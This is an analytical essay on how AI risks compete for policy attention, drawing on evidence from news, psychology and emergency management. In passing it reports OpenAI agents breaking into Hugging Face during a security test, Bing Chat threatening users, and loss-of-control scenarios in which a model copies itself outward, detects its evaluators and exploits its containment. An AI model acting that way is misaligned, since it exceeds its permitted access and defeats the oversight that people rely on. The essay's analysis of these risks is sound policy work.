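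The AI Futures Project also calls the line between speculative and other risks incoherent. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. This shows that the line is blurred, but not that it is useless. The asteroid is a harder case for anyone who wants to give speculative risks less attention, because astronomers responded to it by taking more measurements. If research can settle whether a threat is real, that is a reason to fund the research.

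Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and want more research on AI risks and better monitoring of AI failures. They mainly object to restricting what developers may release. They think familiar threats deserve priority but still don't get enough preparation. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say governments neglect resilience because it needs many agencies and private bodies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence and plan regular tests of whether AI systems can automate AI research.

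### Tractability and the value of finding out

A team can remove a fifth of a familiar threat partly because earlier teams built the tests, trained the experts and rehearsed the response. The cyberdefence industry, for example, largely paid for tools that find software flaws on a scale no person could match. The low figure for a novel threat may therefore partly reflect how little anyone has tried to reduce it, although this doesn't change where the team does most good this year.

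Suppose the team spends one year on research into the novel threat and averts nothing that year. The research has a 50% chance of finding a measure that, for the same yearly effort, removes a quarter of the 2% chance, averting 0.5 points a year. If it finds nothing, the team goes back to the familiar threat and averts 0.2 points a year. From the second year, the team therefore averts an expected 0.35 points a year, compared with 0.2 without the research. The extra 0.15 makes up for the lost year within two years. If the chance of success is only 10%, the extra is 0.03 and recovery takes almost seven years. Research on a poorly understood threat can therefore be the best use of a team, but only if it has a fair chance of producing something useful and there is enough time to use it.

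Uuk and colleagues warn against reading too much into a weak grade, because the evidence for loss of control may look less mature than the evidence for a threat with simpler causes, even when the danger is the same. Loss of control may require several properties to work together, while most experiments test them one at a time. Realistic tests of the most dangerous properties may be irresponsible, because they could mean letting a model try to copy itself onto outside computers. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to adjust their standards of evidence to the structure of each threat, but also not to divert resources from threats with stronger evidence. These recommendations conflict when the budget is fixed, unless the lower standard applies only to inexpensive measures.

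### How much evidence a novel threat should need

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that the approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before acting favours harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster, which contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings before the tenth launch killed its crew. AI companies also hold much of the evidence and can keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report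 on what had gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, counts simulations, adversarial tests and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harm.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a threat to the human species, he suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk of about one in ten million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight. One objection is that anyone could then get a place on the agenda by describing a large enough disaster. This is known as Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger obtains money merely by promising an enormous reward. Price replies that governments should rely on the expertise of the people raising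 the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor say those same probabilities have no foundation. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds a similar difficulty with precautions for AI systems that might be able to suffer, because a probability threshold is little use if nobody can say which side of it a system falls on.

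Other writers restrict precaution to the worst outcomes. Taleb and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle*, reserve it for systemic harm that could end in total, irreversible ruin. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which covers catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, and concludes that it would justify regulating AI without conclusive evidence. But severity alone is a poor test, because people can describe almost anything they fear as potentially ruinous. Taleb and colleagues, for example, apply their principle to genetically modified crops, which most scientific bodies consider no more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones.

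It works better to require more evidence for more burdensome responses. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models and report incidents. Missing information can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule that would supply it. Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project disagree about how fast AI will progress, but many of their policy proposals overlap, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

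Even inexpensive responses add up, because there is no limit to the number of speculative threats. Before anyone assigns an analyst to a threat, the people raising it should therefore have to describe the path to harm step by step and name a finding that would count against it. In 1910, some people feared that the Earth would pass through the tail of Halley's Comet and that gas from the tail would poison everyone. That fear would have met both requirements. Astronomers had detected cyanogen, a poisonous gas, in the comet, and they could also show that the tail was far too thin to do harm. The threat deserved that calculation but no further work.

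Loss of control also passes, though less easily. Uuk and colleagues split it into properties that researchers can test, and some of the results went against it, but how misalignment would lead to mass harm is still poorly specified. That is enough to justify analysts, better tests and compulsory incident reports, but a ban on a whole class of models would need stronger evidence. In one version of the threat, a superintelligent machine hides every sign of its intentions until nobody can stop it. That version fails because no test result could count against it, although it might still be true.

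## The views that novel fears do the displacing, or that worries support each other

Both sides so far agree that familiar threats usually rank above novel ones, but disagree about whether they should. Many critics of AI policy think instead that novel threats displace familiar ones, and that talk of human extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes or will probably cause soon. Other writers doubt that AI risks compete much, because worry about one tends to produce offices, tests and allies that help with the others.

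### The distraction argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Within days, four of the paper's authors objected to the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote that the harms from AI are real and present, and result from what people and companies do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such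 as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that hype "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds.

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), its first main point was that doomsday talk encourages countries to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second was that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. That summer, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed harms they wanted regulators to look at instead, including wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

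An early reply was that people can worry about two things at once, and Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume otherwise. But this overlooks the fact that Congress and the president take up only a few issues at a time. Their stronger point was that the harms are connected. If addictive algorithms worsen a mental health crisis, for example, society will find every other threat harder to deal with.

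Critics say that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would reduce attention to present harms. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Politicians also kept acting on present harms. Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes the same year he vetoed SB 1047, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

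They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, and the criticism began partly as an attack on the institute's own letter, so this conclusion is not neutral. Politicians still dealt with present harms, but they might have done more without the talk of extinction, so crowding out remains possible.

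Events in 2025 offer a better test. If fear of extinction had been drawing attention away from present harms, those harms should have received more attention when governments lost interest in extinction. In January, President Trump revoked Biden's order, ending its provisions on both bias and dangerous models. In February, the summit series that had begun in Britain as the AI Safety Summit met in Paris as the AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone calls the summit's change of name perhaps the best illustration of how quickly interest comes and goes. The same month, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would work on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of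 speech.

Algorithmic bias lost ground at the same time as extinction did. If the distraction argument were right, bias should have gained ground as extinction lost it. A change of government explains much of the American decline, though, so this is an imperfect test.

Some people welcomed the Paris summit's change of subject without claiming that anyone had been distracted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* took the existential threat seriously but held that policymakers with limited resources should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. That claim about priorities could be right even if talk of extinction had never taken time from anything else. Much of the 2023 debate mixed it with the claim that such talk was a distraction. Surveys can settle only part of that debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points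 out that Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not reduce people's concern about current harms, but the experiments left open whether it affects funding and official agendas.

### Narrower complaints

Since 2024, critics have made more specific complaints, which are easier to check. In a Time essay, *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI safety efforts concentrate on one threat, a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus. Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, had warned officials in Washington about this threat as early as 2023. He took a sealed container of test tubes to a building next to the White House and told them that a chatbot had given him the recipe for turning ingredients like these into a deadly pandemic.

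Chemical weapons, improvised explosives, and attacks by states and organised groups get much less attention, although Hersman and Nelson consider such threats more probable. A test for one kind of weapon doesn't cover the others, because making sarin involves quite different steps from making a virus. Yet some companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic without reporting whether they could help with a chemical or explosive attack.

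This counts against the view that precedent determines a threat's rank. Sarin has killed people on the Tokyo subway and bombs kill people every year, whereas no terrorist has caused a pandemic. Companies apparently gave more weight to the possible death toll, and perhaps to the test tubes, than to past cases. But the essay is weak evidence of displacement. A company that publishes no chemical test may have run one privately, and a pandemic could kill so many more people that the emphasis is justified. To show displacement, Hersman and Nelson would need an example of a company that cut its chemical work, or declined to expand it, to pay for work on viruses.

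Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the focus on CBRN weapons as a whole has "occluded" discussion of how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. They say that officials who are thinking about CBRN weapons discuss limits on the computing power used to train a model, or on releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Neither limit does much to stop an army from buying access to a commercial model and using it to pick targets. However, governments seldom want to restrict their own forces, and the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems outright, so military AI might be just as neglected if nobody had worried about AI and bioweapons.

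After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation, many commentators called the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, say that these labels hide decisions by management. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, and it resumed the evaluation two days after an alert about an earlier compromise. They regard the break-in as a conventional failure of safeguards. An investigator who starts by asking why the model behaved as it did may end up defending the company, since a mysterious new event is easier to excuse than a missed alarm.

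Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make the same objection to the first brief from a UN scientific panel on AI. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls the story of rogue machines a distraction from poor engineering. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, adds that the story leads lawmakers to the wrong rules. They favor a kill switch to stop an overpowerful machine, when the incident showed a need for independent audits and clear liability. Klonick also warns that a regulatory scheme is hard to replace once it exists.

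OpenAI's conduct has received plenty of attention so far, though. Nguyen and colleagues themselves list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The UN brief does discuss civil liability, though Tucker and colleagues think it gives far too much weight to technical fixes. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that Klonick criticises, would also require large AI companies to report safety incidents, and mandatory reporting is first on her own list of better rules. Talk of rogue machines could still harm the inquiries if investigators spend their time on the agents' logs and neglect the managers' messages. What investigators demand from OpenAI should show whether this is happening.

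### Worries as complements

Arvind Narayanan, an advocate of resilience, has publicly said that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He pointed out that since Biden's order, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

A government might, for example, set up an incident-reporting system because chatbots were giving people dangerous medical advice. The same staff could then take a report that a model had tried to switch off its own monitoring. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in 2023 that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

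Advocates can also connect worries deliberately, through issue linkage. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The association with nuclear war was already old. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* traces fears of AI partly to the films that followed the first atomic bombs, among them *Dr. Strangelove* and *Godzilla*, and describes their influence as unhelpful.

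Whittlestone, who advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, recommends a more practical form of linkage to advocates whose governments have lost interest in AI safety. She says they should look for proposals that reduce AI risks and "genuinely" serve another goal, and should not pretend to serve that goal to get a safety measure through. One of her examples, using AI to develop vaccines faster, might limit the damage from an engineered pathogen but wouldn't stop a runaway AI system. Another, better government monitoring of AI capabilities, would help with both, and ministers who care mainly about innovation might pay for it.

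*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed plan for the United States. It applies methods from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to three emergencies: an AI system that escapes control, a foreign actor's theft of a powerful model, and people who get round a model's safeguards to make biological weapons. It proposes a government unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and warn national security advisers, a hotline with trained staff, regular drills, and auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors in nuclear safety. Officials who doubted that loss of control was likely would still have reason to fund most of the plan, because of the threats from theft and biological weapons.

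### Whether the novel threat survives linkage

After linkage, a novel threat keeps its own character only if the institution also works on the features that the familiar threat lacks.

Wasil and colleagues' plan appears to meet this condition. In their scenario, a company uses AI to automate its research, and capabilities grow until nobody can control the process. The system wins employees' trust, recognises when evaluators are testing it and finds flaws in the software meant to contain it. None of this comes from a bioterrorism plan, but the borrowed remedies address only part of it. A hotline would help the worried employees, who don't know whom to contact. An auditor would have a harder time, because even the company's own evaluators don't believe they could tell if the system was lying.

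Whether linkage helps depends on how much time a joint unit gives to the features peculiar to loss of control. Suppose advocates can make one budget request. They can ask for five analysts to work only on loss of control, with a 10% chance of success, or for a ten-person unit that also covers weapons and hacking, with a 60% chance. The first request yields an expected 0.5 analysts working on loss of control. If the joint unit gives a fifth of its time to the features peculiar to loss of control, the second yields the equivalent of 1.2 and is clearly better. If it gives them only a twentieth, the second yields 0.3, and the advocates should have asked for the separate team.

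The little evidence on what happens after linkage is mixed. In defence engineering, safety means reducing risk to a tolerable level, and demanding standards apply. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have used a looser meaning of the word, together with talk of an arms race, to promote frameworks that fall short of those standards. More encouragingly, five months after changing its name, Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. It would have had little reason to do so if it had absorbed only the familiar part of its new brief.

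Association with a familiar worry can also hurt a novel one. Some people who fear extinction complain that American officials came to associate "safety" with efforts to police bias, and stopped listening before anyone mentioned loss of control. Remedies can conflict too. Restricting the most capable models to a few closely watched organisations might make loss of control less likely, but it would give those organisations more power.

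AI safety and AI ethics researchers don't cooperate much either. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that they mostly keep to their own group and that the connections between the groups are fragile. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined 3,555 papers and found several problems that both fields study, so they have something to cooperate on. If worries about AI support each other, it is probably more through laws and offices than through joint research.

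### Where the four views part

The disagreements are about whether total attention is fixed, whether familiarity distorts rankings, why previously neglected threats moved up the agenda, and whether AI agendas fit each view's predictions.

| | Familiar threats push novel ones off | Familiar threats deserve priority | Novel fears distract | Worries support each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is attention fixed? | Largely, within one office or budget | Yes in any one year, so it should go where it prevents most harm | Largely, among lawmakers and journalists | No, worry about one risk can enlarge the total |
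| Does familiarity distort rankings? | Yes, in favour of familiar threats | Little, because it goes with better evidence and remedies | Less than drama does | Perhaps, but linkage can turn this to a novel threat's advantage |
| What moved earlier neglected threats? | A near miss, or some other substitute for precedent | Better evidence and workable remedies | Vivid stories and powerful backers | Attachment to an issue already on the agenda |
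| What should AI agendas show? | Weapons and cyberattacks above loss of control, by more than the evidence justifies | The same order, in line with the evidence | Speculative catastrophes above present harms | Attention to several risks rising together |

Counting what AI policies cover isn't enough to tell all four views apart. A finding that weapons and cyberattacks rank far above loss of control would fit both views in the first two columns, and only evidence about how people misjudge risks, or about what each measure achieves, could separate them. If attention to several risks rises together, that favours the view that worries support each other, unless a general boom in AI policy raised them all and one would have risen faster without the others.

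The count also depends on how researchers classify AI-assisted biological weapons. These weapons are familiar if the test is whether a threat fits an existing template, but Khlaaf and colleagues see them as a hypothetical danger that hides what armies are doing with AI now. Researchers could therefore cite a large budget for biological risks as evidence that familiar threats crowd out novel ones, or that speculative threats crowd out present ones. To tell which is happening, they would also need to record which threat lost staff or money when that budget grew.

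## Is attention to risks a fixed quantity?

One threat can crowd out another only where attention is limited. Researchers have looked for such limits in news coverage, people's worries and government.

### Competition for news

In the early 1990s, an American evening newscast had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually had seven or eight. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, used such limits to argue that issues compete in a zero-sum game, where one can rise only if another falls. Zhu doubted that more channels would change this, because viewers' time and concentration don't grow with the number of outlets. Even when pollsters let people list as many issues as they like, the average person names no more than four or five.

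Zhu's model describes how public concern moves between issues. For two issues, such as a war and the federal budget deficit, it comes down to this:

change in the share of people naming the war = b × (war stories × share naming the deficit) − c × (deficit stories × share naming the war)

The first product represents people who switch from the deficit to the war because of war coverage, and the second represents people who switch the other way. The numbers b and c, which Zhu estimated from data, measure how strongly coverage causes people to switch. Suppose b and c are equal, and 30% of people name the deficit while 10% name the war. If the deficit gets 30 stories a week and the war gets ten, the war's gains and losses cancel out, since 10 × 30 equals 30 × 10. If the war also gets 30 stories, it gains people until the two issues are level. In the long run, concern is divided in the same proportions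 as coverage.

Zhu tested the model on the deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, using 16 national polls and counts of stories in the *Times* and on three television networks. Deficit stories drew public attention away from the war, mainly around the government shutdown of October 1990. War stories drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and again as the American-led attack approached. Contrary to the model, stories about the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters speculated about damage to the economy.

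Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competitive, but only two of those four were statistically significant. The three issues made up just 40% of answers. The polls also asked for the country's most important problem, which largely forces a trade-off. Someone who becomes alarmed about a war will appear to have stopped caring about the deficit, even if they are as alarmed about it as before.

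*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) provides stronger evidence. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims got no relief from the US government. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size. Two days later the US ambassador declared that storm a disaster, and its victims got relief.

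Two storms are too few to establish a pattern, so Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19%. Comparing covered with uncovered disasters would be misleading because worse disasters get both more coverage and more relief, and officials who already plan to help may alert the press. The researchers therefore needed an instrumental variable, something that changed a disaster's coverage but was unrelated to how badly its victims needed help.

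One measure of competing news was whether the disaster happened around the time of an Olympic Games. The other was "news pressure", the number of minutes the networks spent on their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On the day a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, for example, those items took up 16 and a half minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to get on the news and about 6 points less likely to get relief. It needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as a disaster at an ordinary time. A disaster when news pressure was highest needed about six times as many deaths as one when it was lowest. Neither the Olympics nor news pressure was related to the number of people killed or affected, so the disasters that coincided with busy news periods weren't milder.

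Eisensee and Strömberg checked whether the Olympics affected relief by distracting officials directly rather than through the news. The effect was just as strong when they removed the 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984 summer games, which had caused political disputes. When they left out the one-third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure, the estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, though it became much less precise.

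This crowding out affected what the government did, but mainly in borderline cases. On average, coverage raised the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points. For disasters that got on the news only when little else was happening, the estimate was around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. A huge disaster such as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have got relief anyway. The decisions were also small and quick, since for most of the period a declaration initially let the ambassador release at most $25,000. A ministry that plans its staffing over several years may be less influenced by that month's television news.

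The competing news wasn't always about threats, and coverage of one threat sometimes made coverage of similar ones more likely. A disaster was about 7% more likely to get coverage if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. A biological scare might therefore draw reporters to other biological threats, but a threat unlike anything else in the news wouldn't get this boost.

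The networks covered about 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but under 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages, which are equally old threats, so they weren't simply favouring what they knew. A food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in 135 million articles from 123 countries, published since 2016. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires got much more coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. The growth of online news evidently hasn't removed the preference for sudden events, though this finding doesn't show that one disaster displaced another.

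### Worry and attention

Psychologists have proposed a similar limit for individuals, known as the finite pool of worry. Weber (2006) wrote that as worry about one risk increases, concern about others goes down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". Weber credits the idea to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. In their 1991 experiments on how people prefer to time emotional events, people generally preferred to spread out bad ones, as if coping with one used up something they needed for the next.

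In an experiment Weber describes, Argentine farmers made planting decisions and rated their worries from 0 to 10. They then received a forecast of bad weather and made the decisions again. Their worry about the climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. Weber also suggests that Americans' fear of terrorism after the September 11 attacks lowered their concern about the environment and civil liberties.

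*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress*, a 2026 paper, lists two alternatives to the idea that people can only worry so much. People under pressure may deliberately give a slow-moving hazard lower priority, so a fall in worry about it doesn't prove that they have reached a limit. Worry may also spread, so that someone frightened by one threat becomes more anxious about others.

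COVID-19 let researchers test whether attention to risks is fixed, because it frightened almost everyone at once. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. They measured how serious people thought climate change was in four ways, and three of the measures did not change significantly. The fourth, the threat to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When asked to compare the two, 55% said climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% said COVID-19 was. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

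People were just as convinced that climate change was serious, but they talked about it less than half as much. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that attention may be finite but that there is little evidence that worry is.

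For an earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020) collected 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from December 2019 to August 2020. When people became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to become more worried about climate change too. But attention to climate change and terrorism fell, while attention to unemployment and the economy rose. As with the recession in Zhu's study, a threat gained attention when people saw it as a consequence of the threat in the headlines.

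*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) reached a different conclusion about worry. It used lists of emotional words to analyse nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022. Expressions of fear and anxiety declined during surges of COVID-19, even after allowing for media coverage, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. But tweets show what people choose to write, and the most anxious people may have switched to writing about the virus. Repeated surveys of the same people are better evidence of what they feel, so attention is probably more limited than worry.

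### The experiments on AI headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether frightening people about AI's future makes them care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

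One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

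Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it, which the researchers call capability. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up two things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely a harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In the third, participants answered all three questions. The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks a result that was still statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, and a dash means no reported result.

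| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

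The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. In the first study, they also made people think it was more capable of causing present harms. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger third study. In the third study, people in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and about equal in impact.

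These results are good evidence against a finite pool of worry about AI. They are much weaker evidence about attention, because the questionnaire directed people's attention to present harms. Someone who had just read about human extinction might not think about biased hiring software unprompted, but would still call it serious when asked. The COVID-19 studies found this combination of steady worry and reduced attention.

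The participants also gave their ratings in a single online session, so the experiments can't show what years of such headlines would do. The participants also didn't have to divide up a budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the effects on expertise remain an open question. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

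Hoes and Gilardi's article also tests only whether the speculative threat displaces present harms, not whether familiar threats displace novel ones. To test the latter, researchers could show people a month of stories about AI-designed pathogens, then ask them to divide 20 analysts among several threats, without mentioning loss of control to them. If fewer people thought of loss of control than in a control group, that would be a loss of attention. If people thought of it as often but gave it fewer analysts, they might have changed their priorities instead. Ideally, the participants would be officials who make such decisions.

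### What leaders and offices can handle

Jones and Baumgartner's theory of punctuated equilibrium assumes a similar limit in government, where leaders can take up only a few issues at once. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), they argued that governments have far more information about problems than their leaders can use, so leaders tend to underreact for long periods and then overreact when an issue reaches them. They found this pattern in US federal budgets. Most yearly changes were tiny, a few were enormous, and medium-sized changes were rarer than expected if spending adjusted smoothly to problems.

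Specialist offices ease this limit by working in parallel, but they still need leaders' attention to get a new law, a much bigger budget or a decision in a dispute between departments. Influenza specialists keep working when influenza drops off the president's agenda, but if a threat has no office and work on it depends entirely on a few ministers, that work may stop when they turn to something else. The limit on leaders' attention can therefore reduce work on novel threats more than on familiar ones, even if leaders have no preference between them. The effect should shrink once a novel threat gets its own staff.

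Zhu called the policy agenda zero-sum by definition, because governments must set priorities within scarce resources, and suggested that budgets are the best measure of it. The zero-sum claim is too strong, because a legislature can raise taxes, borrow, or approve new spending after a shock, so funding for one threat can grow without cuts to another.

### Terrorism and hurricanes, 2001 to 2005

The United States tested both possibilities after the September 11 attacks. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had long followed an "all-hazards" approach, in which the same plans cover floods, industrial accidents and terrorism. In 2003 FEMA became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose main concern was terrorism.

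The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed how the Department of Homeland Security was preparing first responders, such as police, firefighters and ambulance crews. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005) reported that the department had awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion in four years, primarily to prepare for terrorism. In the 2005 fiscal year, most of its grant money for first responders went to three programmes that focused on terrorism. Twelve of the department's 15 planning scenarios were terrorist attacks. The planners hadn't ranked the scenarios by risk, because they meant to use them only to work out what responders needed to be able to do.

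State officials and local responders told GAO that the Department of Homeland Security's grants focused too heavily on terrorism. They looked for equipment and training that would also help in the emergencies they regularly faced. President Bush had ordered an all-hazards approach in 2003, but Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) reports that two years later the department had still not applied risk-based management, which means comparing threats and spending accordingly. GAO released its report on 11 August 2005, eighteen days before Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast.

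Much of the terrorism money was new, so terrorism had not necessarily crowded out hurricanes. Before 2001, the federal government had mostly provided resources ahead of large disasters and helped with recovery afterwards. It then began spending billions on local planning, equipment and training. Natural disasters could therefore receive a small share of federal grants without local departments having less to spend on them.

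Counterterrorism money also bought things that are useful in a hurricane. The department had listed 36 capabilities that responders needed, and GAO found that 30 of them, including search and rescue, applied to natural disasters and accidents as well as terrorist attacks. Most of the other six were for preventing attacks, which has no equivalent for hurricanes. Department officials said that grant rules had always allowed equipment to serve both purposes, and they promoted this flexibility more actively in 2005.

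Staff time can run short even when budgets grow, and spending figures don't show this. Suppose a fire department has 100 firefighters, each with 40 hours a year for training, and spends all of those hours on fires, floods and storms. A federal grant then pays for each firefighter to spend 15 hours training for chemical attacks. The department's budget grows, but training for its usual emergencies falls from 4,000 hours to 2,500 unless the grant also pays for overtime. Some of the chemical training will help in a flood, so the real loss is smaller than 1,500 hours, but it may not be zero.

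GAO had no good way to measure such losses. Without basic, comparable standards for first responders' performance, it was difficult to tell what the grants had achieved. Katrina doesn't show whether such losses occurred either, because the levees and floodwalls that failed in New Orleans were the work of the Army Corps of Engineers and had nothing to do with these grants. Some cuts to disaster work had other causes. The Bush administration proposed ending Project Impact, a programme that helped communities reduce damage from future disasters, in February 2001, seven months before the attacks.

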